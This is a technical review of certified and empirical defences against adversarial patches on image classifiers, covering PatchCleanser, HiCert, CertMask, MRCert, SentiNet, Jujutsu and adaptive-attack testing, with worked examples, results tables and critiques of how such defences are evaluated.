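PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image and classifies what remains. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker controls nothing in the remaining image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must form a covering set, in which every patch the threat model allows fits entirely inside at least one mask.

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
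2. Otherwise, note the most common label (the majority) and pick out the masks that gave any other label.
3. Keep each of those masks in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify again. If all the results for one first mask agree, return their label.
4. If no mask passes step 3, return the majority label.

The only fact the proof needs about the clean image is that the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which is the same as using that mask alone. Suppose an attacker adds an allowed patch, and let $m^*$ be a mask that covers it. The attacked and clean images are identical when $m^*$ is applied to both.

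Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because $m^*$ gives the correct one, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one. Step 3 can't either. If a first mask gives a wrong label, adding $m^*$ produces a doubly masked clean image, which the classifier labels correctly, so the labels for that first mask don't all agree. Step 4 could return a wrong label only if the majority label were wrong. In that case, $m^*$ is among the dissenting masks, and adding any second mask to it produces a doubly masked clean image. The classifier labels all of these correctly, so step 3 returns the correct label before the algorithm reaches step 4.

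So the defender can certify a test image without attacking it, by classifying the clean image under every pair of masks and comparing each prediction with the true label.

### A worked example

The size of the masks depends on the side of the image $n$, the side of the largest patch $p$, and the number of mask positions per axis $k$. Xiang and colleagues choose the stride $s$, the distance between neighbouring masks, and the mask side $w$ as

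$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad w = p + s - 1.$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per axis, the stride is $\lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and the mask side is $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which makes 36 masks. The first covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so the first mask still covers it, and the second mask covers a patch that starts at pixel 33. Certifying one image takes 666 checks, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different masks.

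For a 50-pixel patch, the stride is 30 and the mask side is 79. Two 64-pixel masks can hide about 16 percent of the image, and two 79-pixel masks about 25 percent. An image can therefore be certified against a five percent patch only if the classifier labels it correctly with up to a quarter of the image hidden, wherever the two masks are placed. If the object is small, one mask may hide all of it.

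The guarantee therefore weakens as the bound grows. The last column below gives Xiang and colleagues' results on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The two middle columns follow from the formulas.

| Patch side (share of image) | Mask side | Most that two masks can hide | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels (1%) | 56 pixels | 12% | 66.4% |
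| 32 pixels (2%) | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 pixels (3%) | 69 pixels | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels (8%) | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels (25%) | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

A five percent patch falls between the third and fourth rows, so its certified accuracy should be between 46 and 59 percent. Clean accuracy hardly changes across the rows, from 84.1 percent in the first to above 80 percent in the last, probably because the algorithm can fall back on the majority label when a few masked versions of a clean image are hard to classify.

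These figures depend on the model and dataset as well as the patch size. Replacing the transformer with a ResNet lowers certified accuracy from 62.1 to 53.0 percent for a patch covering 2 percent of the image. On ImageNette, which has ten easily separated classes, the transformer version reaches 96.4 percent.

The number of masks also affects computing time. The masks are larger than the patch because there are only six positions per axis. With a mask at every pixel position, each could be as small as the patch, but a 32-pixel patch would then need 37,249 masks and nearly 700 million pairs. With only four masks, each would have to be 128 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues tried sets of 4 to 36 masks on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their most accurate setting certified 62.2 percent of the images and took 672 milliseconds per image, while the fastest certified 44.3 percent and took 79 milliseconds.

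### Other shapes and more than one patch

These results are for a single square patch. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, as *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* points out, but not a long strip of the same area. PatchCleanser can handle strips if the defender adds masks of other shapes. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, six rectangles are enough to contain every rectangle of up to 1 percent of the area. They range from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, with intermediate shapes such as 23 by 38. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so a 12 by 83 rectangle contains it.

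On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy against a patch covering 1 percent of the image fell from 68.2 percent when the guarantee covered only squares to 49.8 percent when it covered all rectangles.

Splitting the same patch area in two lowers the share of images that can be certified. PatchCleanser certified 45.8 percent of 500 ImageNet images against two separate 1 percent squares, compared with 63.2 percent against one 2 percent square. The result is lower because removing two patches takes two masks, so the proof requires the classifier to be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of checks per image from 666 to 66,711. *MRCert* reports that two recent certified defences could not certify a single 224-pixel image against two larger patches, each 48 by 48 pixels and together covering about 9 percent of the image.

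### Certified detection and HiCert

Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the right label. McCoyd and colleagues' 2020 defence detects patches, and its basic form needs one round of masks. It raises a warning if any masked version of the image gets a different label from the unmasked image. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every mask, and an attacker then adds a patch that produces a wrong label. The mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the unmasked image's label, so the system raises a warning.

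More images can be certified when only one mask hides part of the image. When Xiang and colleagues ran such a detector with the same masks as PatchCleanser, it certified up to 74.3 percent of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. The guarantee is weaker, however, because an attacker who can't get a wrong answer past the detector can still trigger a warning every time, leaving a driverless car without the answer it needs.

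Zhou and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with HiCert. Ordinary one-mask detection can't certify an image if even one masked version gets the wrong label. HiCert certifies such an image if the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold $\tau$. In return, it has to warn more often, whenever a masked version gets a different label from the whole image or the same label with confidence below $\tau$.

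The proof again uses the mask that covers the patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is the same as the masked clean image, so the model labels it either correctly, or wrongly but with low confidence. A correct label differs from the attacker's label, which triggers a warning. A wrong label either differs from the attacker's label or matches it with low confidence, and HiCert warns in both cases.

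The results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet show the tradeoff. The classifier's clean accuracy was 82.5 percent throughout. A false alert is a warning on a clean image that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Detector | Certified accuracy | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% |

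If $\tau$ were 1, HiCert would warn on every image and could certify them all, but it would be useless. A detector's certified accuracy therefore means little without its false alert rate. At $\tau = 0.8$, HiCert also raised certified accuracy from 75.0 to 88.4 percent on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes, with a 2.4 percent patch) and from 74.3 to 91.7 percent on GTSRB (German traffic signs, with a 2 percent patch).

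Zhou and colleagues also tested how conservative the proofs are by using a 32-pixel patch to attack images that one-mask agreement could not certify. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the attack got past the detector on almost all of these images, so the missing certificates reflected real weaknesses. On GTSRB, it worked on little more than a quarter, so many of the uncertified traffic signs may have been safe.

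### Recovering the label in one round

CertMask, presented at a 2026 conference, aims to recover the correct label without PatchCleanser's second round. It uses smaller masks, spaced so closely that in the main experiments at least six of them cover any allowed patch. If the masked predictions disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

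*CertMask* reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 77.6, 75.5 and 74.0 percent for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image, which is 11 to 15 points higher than PatchCleanser with the same kind of network. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4 percent patch, it reports 96.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for PatchCleanser.

But the paper's theorems establish only how many masks cover the patch, not whether the vote then gives the right answer. Suppose six masks cover the patch completely, and a seventh covers just enough of it to stop it working. The correct label now appears seven times instead of exactly six. If the attacker has flipped all the other predictions, the majority label is wrong, and CertMask returns it. PatchCleanser has a second round to deal with this kind of situation. The 75.5 percent figure is close to the 74.3 percent for detection with single masks, which may be relevant.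 A check that the clean image is still classified correctly under each single mask would produce a figure of about that size, but that condition is enough only for detection. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, the CertMask figures shouldn't be ranked against PatchCleanser's.

The saving in computation is doubtful too. *CertMask* compares a cost proportional to the number of masks with one proportional to its square, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, its own formula gives

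$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

predictions for every image. PatchCleanser with six positions per axis makes 36 when the first round agrees, as it usually does on clean images, and 1,296 in the worst case. *CertMask* reports no running times that could settle the matter.

### Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

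PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels. They estimate how often the defence would withstand an attack, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee the answer on any particular image in use. An operator might want such a guarantee, for example to let a machine act alone whenever its answer comes with a certificate, but an image from a camera has no label and may already contain a patch.

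One fix is to run the check with the model's own answer in place of the true label. *MRCert* proves that this check never certifies a successfully attacked version of a certifiable image. When a mask covers the patch, the model returns the original label, which differs from its answer on the attacked image, so the check fails.

MRCert gets around this by using more masks. A certificate for a patched image has to hold for every image that one further patch could turn it into. The clean image is one of these, since a second patch in the same place could restore the original pixels. If the answer is the same for all of them, it is also the answer for the clean image. But these images also include ones with two separate patches, and a proof against two patches requires combinations of four masks. Four masks of the size in the worked example can hide about a third of the image.

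The drawback is visible in the results. On ImageNet, 38.7 percent of clean images would receive certificates for all their patched versions with 16-pixel patches, and 15.6 percent would with 32-pixel patches. On ImageNette, the shares were 87.4 and 66.7 percent. *MRCert* also describes an attack that was actually run on 500 images. MRCert gave the correct label and a certificate to 35.1 percent of the successfully attacked ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, and to 24.8 percent with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

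MRCert does worse than PatchCURE on the ordinary measure. With 32-pixel patches, it certified 39.5 percent of clean ImageNet images, compared with PatchCURE's 53.4 percent. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.5 seconds per image.

### Outside the bound

All these proofs require knowing the largest patch size in advance. The 64-pixel masks above, for example, work for patches of up to 32 pixels. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 covers pixels 32 to 64. The first mask misses pixel 64 and the second misses pixel 32, so no mask covers the whole patch and the proof no longer applies. In practice, a patch with one exposed edge will often fail, but that isn't guaranteed.

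A defender can allow for this by assuming a larger patch than expected. Planning for a 64-pixel square also covers every smaller square, but in the results above it lowers the certified share of ImageNet from 62.1 to 46.1 percent.

The assumption that the patch is a single region is harder to repair. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues dropped it and let the attacker spread the altered pixels around the image. These distributed patches got past PatchCleanser in their experiments, and some of the wrong answers passed the certification check. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover scattered patches, but an operator who trusted such a certificate would be worse off than one who had none. *DorPatch* also reports that an earlier attack using several separate stickers did not defeat PatchCleanser, so scattering alone was not enough.

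A certificate against this attacker would have to hold for any $B$ pixels, wherever they are. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* outlines one based on interval bounds. It widens the range of each first-layer unit by the sum of that unit's $B$ largest absolute weights, which is the most that $B$ altered pixels could contribute. The paper presents its results for this case as preliminary.

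The narrower proofs are still useful because, within the bound, they hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A robust accuracy measured against today's attacks may fall when a better attack appears. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a certified defence doesn't need testing against adaptive attacks. That is true of the theorem, but the code that implements it can contain mistakes, and running a real attack is an easy way to look for them. Zhou and colleagues ran one and found that, for every detector, the share of images that withstood it was above the certified share, as it should be.

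### What a certified result has to state

Reports of certified accuracy should state the size, shape and number of patches, because changing the shape or number alone can lower the accuracy by almost 20 points, even if the area stays the same. The dataset and the underlying classifier can affect certified accuracy more than the difference between two defences does.

An evaluation should also specify whether the certificate guarantees a correct label, a warning, or a certificate that is still available after the image has been attacked. Results for a detector should include its false alert rate. Every certified figure should be reported with clean accuracy, because clean accuracy limits the certified accuracy of a defence that recovers labels, and because some defences reduce it considerably. In the *MRCert* comparison, a defence that classifies partial views of the image certified slightly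 more ImageNet images than MRCert at 32 pixels (41.2 against 39.5 percent), but it classified 71.4 percent of clean images correctly, about ten points fewer than MRCert.

Evaluations should report the number of masked predictions and the measured time on named hardware, separately for clean and attacked images. An attacker who can make PatchCleanser's first-round predictions disagree can force it to run a second round, so a defence that is fast enough for clean video may fall behind when someone holds up a patch.

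## Experiments on one patch used across many images

The detectors SentiNet and Jujutsu recognise a patch by its effect on other images, so their success depends on how universal the attacker's patch is. The proofs behind certified defences do not rely on one patch working on many images.

### Measuring cross-image transferability

The experiment needs two separate sets of images. The attacker designs a patch $p$ on the first set. The tester then pastes it into $n$ images $x_i$ from the second set, at positions $l_i$, and computes the share that receive the target label:

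$$\hat{s}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(p, x_i, l_i)) = \hat{y}\big].$$

Success on the images used to design a patch is weak evidence that it works on others, because the patch may exploit details found only in those images. The tester should exclude images that already show the target object.

Even when the training and test images are separate, choosing a patch by its test score can exaggerate its success. Chen and colleagues trained each patch for 30 rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test images. With 10,000 test images the exaggeration is probably tiny, but choosing the version on a third set of images would remove it.

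The tester then repeats the measurement with an unoptimised patch $p_0$ of the same size, in the same images and positions. The difference $\hat{s}(p) - \hat{s}(p_0)$ is the effect of the optimised pattern. This control matters most for untargeted attacks, because a plain square that hides a bird's head can change the label by itself. A plain square will almost never produce one chosen label out of 1,000, such as "toaster", so the control matters less for targeted attacks.

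*OmniPatch* (2026) presents a universal attack on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compares its optimised patch with a random one. One network, PIDNet-S, scored 0.870 on clean images, 0.865 with a random patch and 0.730 with the optimised patch. Covering part of the image therefore accounts for about 0.005 of the 0.140 drop.

### ImageNet-Patch

Designing a universal patch takes time and some skill, and a badly designed one makes a defence look better than it is. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides ten finished patches that anyone can paste into test images. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, about five percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, and targets a different label, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar".

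They optimised each patch on 20 images, against three networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre. They then applied all ten patches to 5,000 other images with new random rotations and shifts, producing 50,000 attacked images. The table shows averages over the ten patches for seven of the networks they tested.

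| Network | Used in the design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target label first | Target label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
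| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Every row uses new test images, so the first three rows measure only transfer across images, and the others also measure transfer across models. The patches produced the target label 43 percent of the time on the three networks used to design them, but only 7 percent of the time on the three ordinary networks not used in the design. Some of that gap may arise because the ordinary networks are harder to fool in general.

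Kimhi and colleagues took their ten patches from this dataset and tested them on an ordinary ResNet-50, which was also not one of the networks used to design the patches. The modest success rates they found at random positions therefore reflect both the change of network and the random placement.

An attacker with white-box access to the network under test can succeed much more than 43 percent of the time. Chen's ImageNet patches, which cover the same area, succeeded 94 percent of the time after training on 2,000 images against a single network. Pintor and colleagues describe their dataset as a first, approximate check, and say that attacking the model itself gives a more accurate result. Because ImageNet-Patch is a weak attack, a defence that fails against it has a serious problem, and passing is little evidence that the defence would withstand a stronger one.

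In the last row, the target label is almost never predicted, yet accuracy falls by 15.5 points. Pintor and colleagues conclude that networks trained this way still make untargeted errors. They may be right, but a plain square near the middle of the image would also reduce accuracy somewhat, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

A separate test with random patches compared networks' accuracy with and without a patch. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.99, so a network's clean accuracy almost determined its accuracy with a random patch. With optimised patches, the correlation was 0.85 across 127 networks. The comparison between random and optimised patches is weaker than it looks, because the p-value reported for random patches is far too large for a correlation of 0.99 across 127 networks and would fit about nine networks.

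### How SentiNet works

Chou and colleagues reason that a patch that works on any image must dominate the network's prediction wherever it appears. SentiNet looks for such a region and tests it on other images.

1. Classify the image and note the label. Then divide the image into segments, classify those separately, and keep the two most confident other labels.
2. Compute a heat map of the pixels that most support the main label, using a method called Grad-CAM, and keep everything above 15 percent of the maximum. Make further versions of this region by removing the parts that also support the other two labels.
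3. Paste each region into 100 clean images and count how many now receive the original image's label.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that into the 100 images, and record the network's average confidence.
5. Compare the two numbers with those from clean images, and raise an alarm if they lie too far outside the usual range.

Step 4 of the detector controls for occlusion by testing noise of the same shape. A large picture of a dog can change many labels because it covers what was there before, but noise of the same shape would then change many labels too. A small adversarial patch changes many labels, while noise in its place changes few.

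For the main patch test, Chou and colleagues placed the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues at random positions in 400 ImageNet images, covering about a quarter of each image. The patch fooled the VGG-16 network on 338 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those. SentiNet also wrongly flagged just under 5 percent of clean images. With two patches in each image, the attack succeeded 369 times and SentiNet detected 368 of those attacks.

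The SentiNet paper also tested a printed patch, filmed beside a banana in various positions and orientations. The unprotected network classified all 610 frames without the patch correctly and misclassified all 541 frames with it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7 percent of the patched frames and passed 90.2 percent of the clean ones, leaving about 60 false alarms. Taking a majority vote over ten frames removed the errors in both videos. This is encouraging, but 541 frames of one patch and one object provide much less evidence than 541 independent trials would, because neighbouring frames look much alike.

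A partly transparent patch covering more than 35 percent of the image evaded the SentiNet detector while still succeeding 90 percent of the time. An area bound of five percent rules this attack out.

### How Jujutsu works

Jujutsu uses the same idea with fewer trial images, and also tries to restore the correct label.

1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the predicted label, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image, and blur the result so that a dense cluster of influential pixels outweighs an isolated one.
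2. Draw a box around the highest point. The box covers about 20 percent of the image, four times the area of a five percent patch.
3. Pick two images at random from a hold-out set of 1,000, and paste the contents of the box over the part of each that matters least to the network.
4. Treat the original image as attacked only if both hold-out images now receive its label.
5. If so, blank out some or all of the pixels in the box, fill the gap with a generative network that completes missing parts of pictures, and classify the result. If the label changes, return the new one. If it stays the same, treat the alarm as false.

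Pasting over the least important part of the hold-out image keeps its main object visible. When Chen and colleagues pasted at random places instead, detection hardly changed, but false alarms nearly doubled, from 1.6 to 2.9 percent.

The table gives the results of the first four steps.

| Dataset | Detected at 5% | Detected at 6% | Detected at 7% | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 3.8–4.2% |
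| ImageNette | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 8.1–9.2% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Place365 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.5–0.6% |

The false alarms are mostly on the two object datasets, where the box can contain a whole small bird that the network still recognises after it is moved to another photograph. On CelebA the box contains only part of a face, which was never enough to make the network predict that person's identity in another photograph.

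Step 5 reduces false alarms from an average of 3.3 percent to 0.7 percent. With the whole box blanked out and filled in, Jujutsu returned the correct label for 77.5 percent of attacked images on ImageNet, 95.5 percent on ImageNette, 81.4 percent on Place365 and 64.6 percent on CelebA. Without the filling-in, the CelebA figure was 48.1 percent. These figures don't compare directly with ordinary accuracy, because the attacked set includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. This is why the Place365 figure can exceed the network's 54.5 percent accuracy on clean Place365 images.

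Chen and colleagues also reran SentiNet on ImageNet with patches covering 5 to 7 percent of the image. SentiNet detected 73.0 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 7.7 percent, while Jujutsu detected 96.9 percent with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent. The SentiNet paper reported 98.5 percent detection, but on a different network and with patches several times larger. Chen and colleagues attribute SentiNet's result in the rerun to the subtraction in its second step, which they say sometimes removes the patch. This can't be the full explanation if the rerun followed the published algorithm, which also keeps the region as it was before the subtraction.

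In a test with a printed patch and a mobile phone as the object, the patch fooled the network in 80 percent of about 430 frames, and Jujutsu detected up to 95.9 percent of the attacks. Chen and colleagues enlarged the box to about 40 percent of the image for this test because the printed patch filled more of the frame. In real use, a defender would have to choose the box size without having seen the patch.

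### Weaker patches are harder to detect

The patch that Jujutsu detected least often, the five percent one on CelebA, also had the lowest attack success, 83 percent, which may explain the low detection rate. If a patch succeeds on a share $q$ of new images, independently from one image to the next, it succeeds on two hold-out images with probability $q^2$. Here $0.832^2$ is 0.692, almost exactly the detection rate. The match is probably partly luck, since the same calculation gives 88 percent for ImageNet at five percent coverage, where Jujutsu detected 93 percent. The pasted box covers a fifth of the hold-out image, so it may hide more of the competing evidence than the patch alone would.

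On ImageNet, Jujutsu detected 98.8 percent of attacks with one hold-out image, 97.6 percent with two and 96.4 percent with three. These rates match the first, second and third powers of 0.988. False alarms fell from 4.8 percent to 1.8 and then 0.8 percent. Each extra hold-out image reduces false alarms but gives an imperfect patch another chance to fail the test and escape detection.

An attacker can take advantage of this. In the simple model, the share of images on which the patch both fools the network and escapes detection is

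$$q\,(1 - q^2),$$

which is 11 percent at $q = 0.94$ but 38 percent at its maximum, where $q = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. A patch that fails on four images in ten could therefore do more damage than one that almost always works. One of Chen's own experiments points the same way, though less strongly. A patch trained to survive partial masking succeeded on 76.8 percent of ImageNet images without the defence, and Jujutsu missed 23.5 percent of the attacks. The formula predicts that it would miss 41 percent.

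Jujutsu also needs the patch to force the same label on every image. An untargeted patch might cause a dog to be labelled a fox and a cup a bowl, and the comparison in step 4 would show no connection. Chen and colleagues tried handling such attacks by skipping detection and repairing every image. They recovered the right label for 55 percent of attacked images, but the false alarm rate rose to 44 percent.

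### Patches made for one image

An attacker who already has the image can go further and use a patch that stops working as soon as the defence moves it.

*IAP* describes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker knows the network and the image. The attacker looks for a place where the network is sensitive but the texture is busy enough to hide changes. The attack then adjusts the brightness of the original pixels there, keeping each pixel's base colour, until the network assigns the target label 90 percent confidence. This took about 19 seconds per image on one large network. In a study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2 percent of trials.

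The defence tests used ResNet-50, the target label "toaster", and patches made on the unprotected network with no knowledge of the defence. The main experiments fixed the patch at 84 pixels a side, 14 percent of the image. The table shows how often the network still predicted "toaster" with a defence in place. The SAC defence finds patches by their appearance and never pastes them elsewhere.

| Attack | Success against Jujutsu | Success against SAC |
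|---|---|---|
| Brown's universal patch | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| LaVAN | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| GDPA (semi-transparent patch) | 94.0% | 7.4% |
| MPGD (small changes inside the patch) | 95.1% | 11.6% |
| IAP | 99.8% | 100% |

The comparison between the first and last rows does not settle the matter, because the two patches differ in two ways. IAP's patch is specific to one image and far less conspicuous. SAC's complete failure against it can't have anything to do with universality. LaVAN complicates the comparison further, because *IAP* classes it as an image-specific attack and Jujutsu stopped nearly all LaVAN attacks.

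The likely reason is that a strong pattern designed for one image often works on others by accident. *SAP-DIFF* (2025), an attack on face recognition, generated patches for particular faces and moved them onto 500 other faces, where they made the network report the target person in 73 to 99 percent of cases. An attacker gains little from knowing the image if the patch works on other images anyway. GDPA, MPGD and IAP keep the patch similar to the part of the image it covers, so their effect probably depends more on that image.

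*IAP* offers another explanation, that defences search the wrong part of the image. Across four networks, the peak of the Grad-CAM heat map fell outside the patch in about 70 percent of attacked images, but on ResNet-50 the figure was 53.7 percent. In the other 46 percent the peak was inside the patch, and Jujutsu still stopped almost none of the attacks. Jujutsu computes its map differently, so the two maps may not match on every image. But it probably cut out the patch in many cases and then let the image through because the patch had no effect on the hold-out images.

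A cleaner experiment would keep the patch conspicuous and change only its universality, for example by rewarding success on the chosen image and penalising success on others:

$$\max_p \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l)) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim X}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x', l))\big].$$

If Jujutsu missed these patches while SAC still found them, the failure would clearly come from the missing universality.

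### Which attackers need universality

Chou and colleagues replied that hiding a patch from the detector destroys its universality, based on an experiment with patches trained both to fool the network and to keep the heat map away from the patch. They varied the weight on each goal, made 40 patches for every weighting and tried each patch on 100 images. At the best compromise, about 10 percent of attempts both fooled the network and hid the patch. They counted a patch as hidden when the highlighted region overlapped less than half of it.

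In a similar test on Jujutsu, the attack's average success fell from 99 to 4.9 percent. However, the search used 200 training images, instead of the 2,000 used for ordinary patches, because each step was so slow. A single patch for Place365 took around 18 days. A more efficient search might find better patches.

The reply is a good one against an attacker who must choose a patch before seeing the image. Even then, the attack succeeds 10 percent of the time, and a camera that takes many frames gives the patch many chances unless the system combines the frames.

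The reply doesn't apply to an attacker who has the image in advance. Chou and colleagues concede in their discussion that patches which work only with specific images may be a challenge for SentiNet and need further study.

Many attackers fall between these cases. Someone who wants to disguise one stop sign needs a patch that works in every photograph of that sign, but not in photographs of dogs. Pintor and colleagues describe Benz and colleagues' DT-Patch attack, which changes the predicted class for images of chosen classes but not for other images. If the hold-out images come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, nearly all of them would belong to classes that such a patch does not affect. The patch could then be reusable in the only setting the attacker cares about and still be judged harmless. Drawing the hold-out images from that setting would help, provided the defender can guess what it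 is.

### What a test has to include

Tests of a defence that relies on universality should use patches with a range of success rates on held-out images, including some between about 50 and 80 percent. Chen and colleagues excluded patches with success rates below five percent, which would probably have been the hardest for Jujutsu.

Tests should also include image-specific patches, unless the threat model explicitly excludes attackers who know the image. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) excludes them by assuming an attacker whose single patch works across images and models. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a large comparison of defences, also concentrates on universal patches, so its rankings may not hold for image-specific ones. *SpaNN* (2025) uses a patch made for each image in its main classification tests and a universal 50-pixel "electric guitar" patch in an additional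 test. Tests with image-specific patches should also report how often those patches still work when moved to other images, because otherwise a test with a patch like LaVAN's can be mistaken for a test of reuse across images.

Bagley and colleagues film a black screen and a screen of random noise as occlusion controls, to find out how much of a patch's effect comes from its pattern. Defenders can use the same controls to find out what triggers a detector. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one kind of adversarial patch flagged 2 percent of frames with a black patch but every frame with a random-noise patch.

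SentiNet and Jujutsu both measured false alarms on images with no patch. Real streets and shop windows have many harmless stickers, some bright and highly patterned, and the false alarm rate on images containing them could be quite different.

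## Adaptive attacks and what full knowledge demands of a defence test

Chou et al. and Chen et al. both trained patches to evade their own detectors. Researchers also call a test "white-box" when the attacker knows the model but ignores the defence. A defence can do very well in such a test and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Three tests called white-box

A tester can get the patches for a defence test in three ways:

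- **Replay test:** take existing patches, often designed for other models, and try them on the defended model.
- **Undefended-model test:** design new patches with full access to the model but with the defence switched off, then switch it on and measure the result.
- **Adaptive test:** design new patches against the model and the defence running together.

Let $f$ be the model alone and $D$ the defended system, and let $s(D, p, x)$ be 1 when patch $p$ succeeds against $D$ on image $x$ and 0 otherwise. The undefended-model test uses the patch that does best against $f$, and the adaptive test uses the one that does best against $D$:

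$$p_f = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}_x[s(f, p, x)], \qquad p_D = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}_x[s(D, p, x)].$$

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_x[s(D, p_D, x)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_x[s(D, p_f, x)],$$

and the same holds with any replayed patch on the right-hand side. Replay and undefended-model tests therefore give only a lower limit on what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve. That attacker has to fool $D$, so only the adaptive test matches the threat model.

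The difference is clearest in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. This defence produces a new set of weights. An attacker who designs a patch on the old weights does so without access to the defended model's parameters, so the test measures cross-model transfer.

When a defence can raise an alarm, the attacker must make the model answer wrongly without triggering it. The attacker usually minimises a sum such as $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{alarm}}$, where the first term is small when the model is wrong and the second is small when the defence detects nothing suspicious. When a defence makes random choices, an attacker with full knowledge still can't predict the next one, but can average over many of them, just as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles.

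The inequality assumes perfect optimisation. If a real adaptive search produces a weaker patch than an existing one, the existing patch gives the better estimate of the risk. It therefore makes sense to run all three tests and report the highest attack success rate.

### Defence steps without usable gradients

Suppose a defence gives every region of the image a suspicion score and blanks out any region that scores above a threshold. Once it has blanked out the patch, a small change to a patch pixel changes neither which regions are blanked out nor the resulting image. The gradient is therefore zero for every pixel the attacker controls, so a gradient search cannot make progress.

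The tester then records a failed attack, although a zero gradient shows only that small changes make no difference. A very different patch might score just below the threshold and still fool the model, but the search could not find it. Rounding the image or sending it through a separate program that returns no gradients has a similar effect.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed a remedy in 2018 called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real defence $g$ on the image to get $z = g(x)$ and computes the loss $L$ from the model's answer. When working backwards to the pixels, the attacker replaces the derivative of $g$ with that of a simpler function. The simplest choice is to pretend that the defence returned the image unchanged:

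$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z))\,\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This is often reasonable, because most such defences return an image that looks much like the one they received. A bad approximation can waste the attacker's time, but it can't produce a false success, because the tester still tests the finished patch against the real defence.

An attacker can also add the suspicion score to the loss, since the score usually varies smoothly even though the decision to blank does not. The attacker can instead use a gradient-free search, trying many patches and keeping the best.

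### Watermark detection and gradient smoothing

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* tested two early defences in this way in 2020. Digital watermarking, by Hayes, looks for dense groups of pixels that strongly affect the classification loss and masks them. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, looks for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to in a patch. It computes

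$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x)),$$

where $g(x)$ here measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under attack. The attack method is the same throughout, and only its treatment of the defence differs.

| Patch side | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack includes it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack includes it |
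|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

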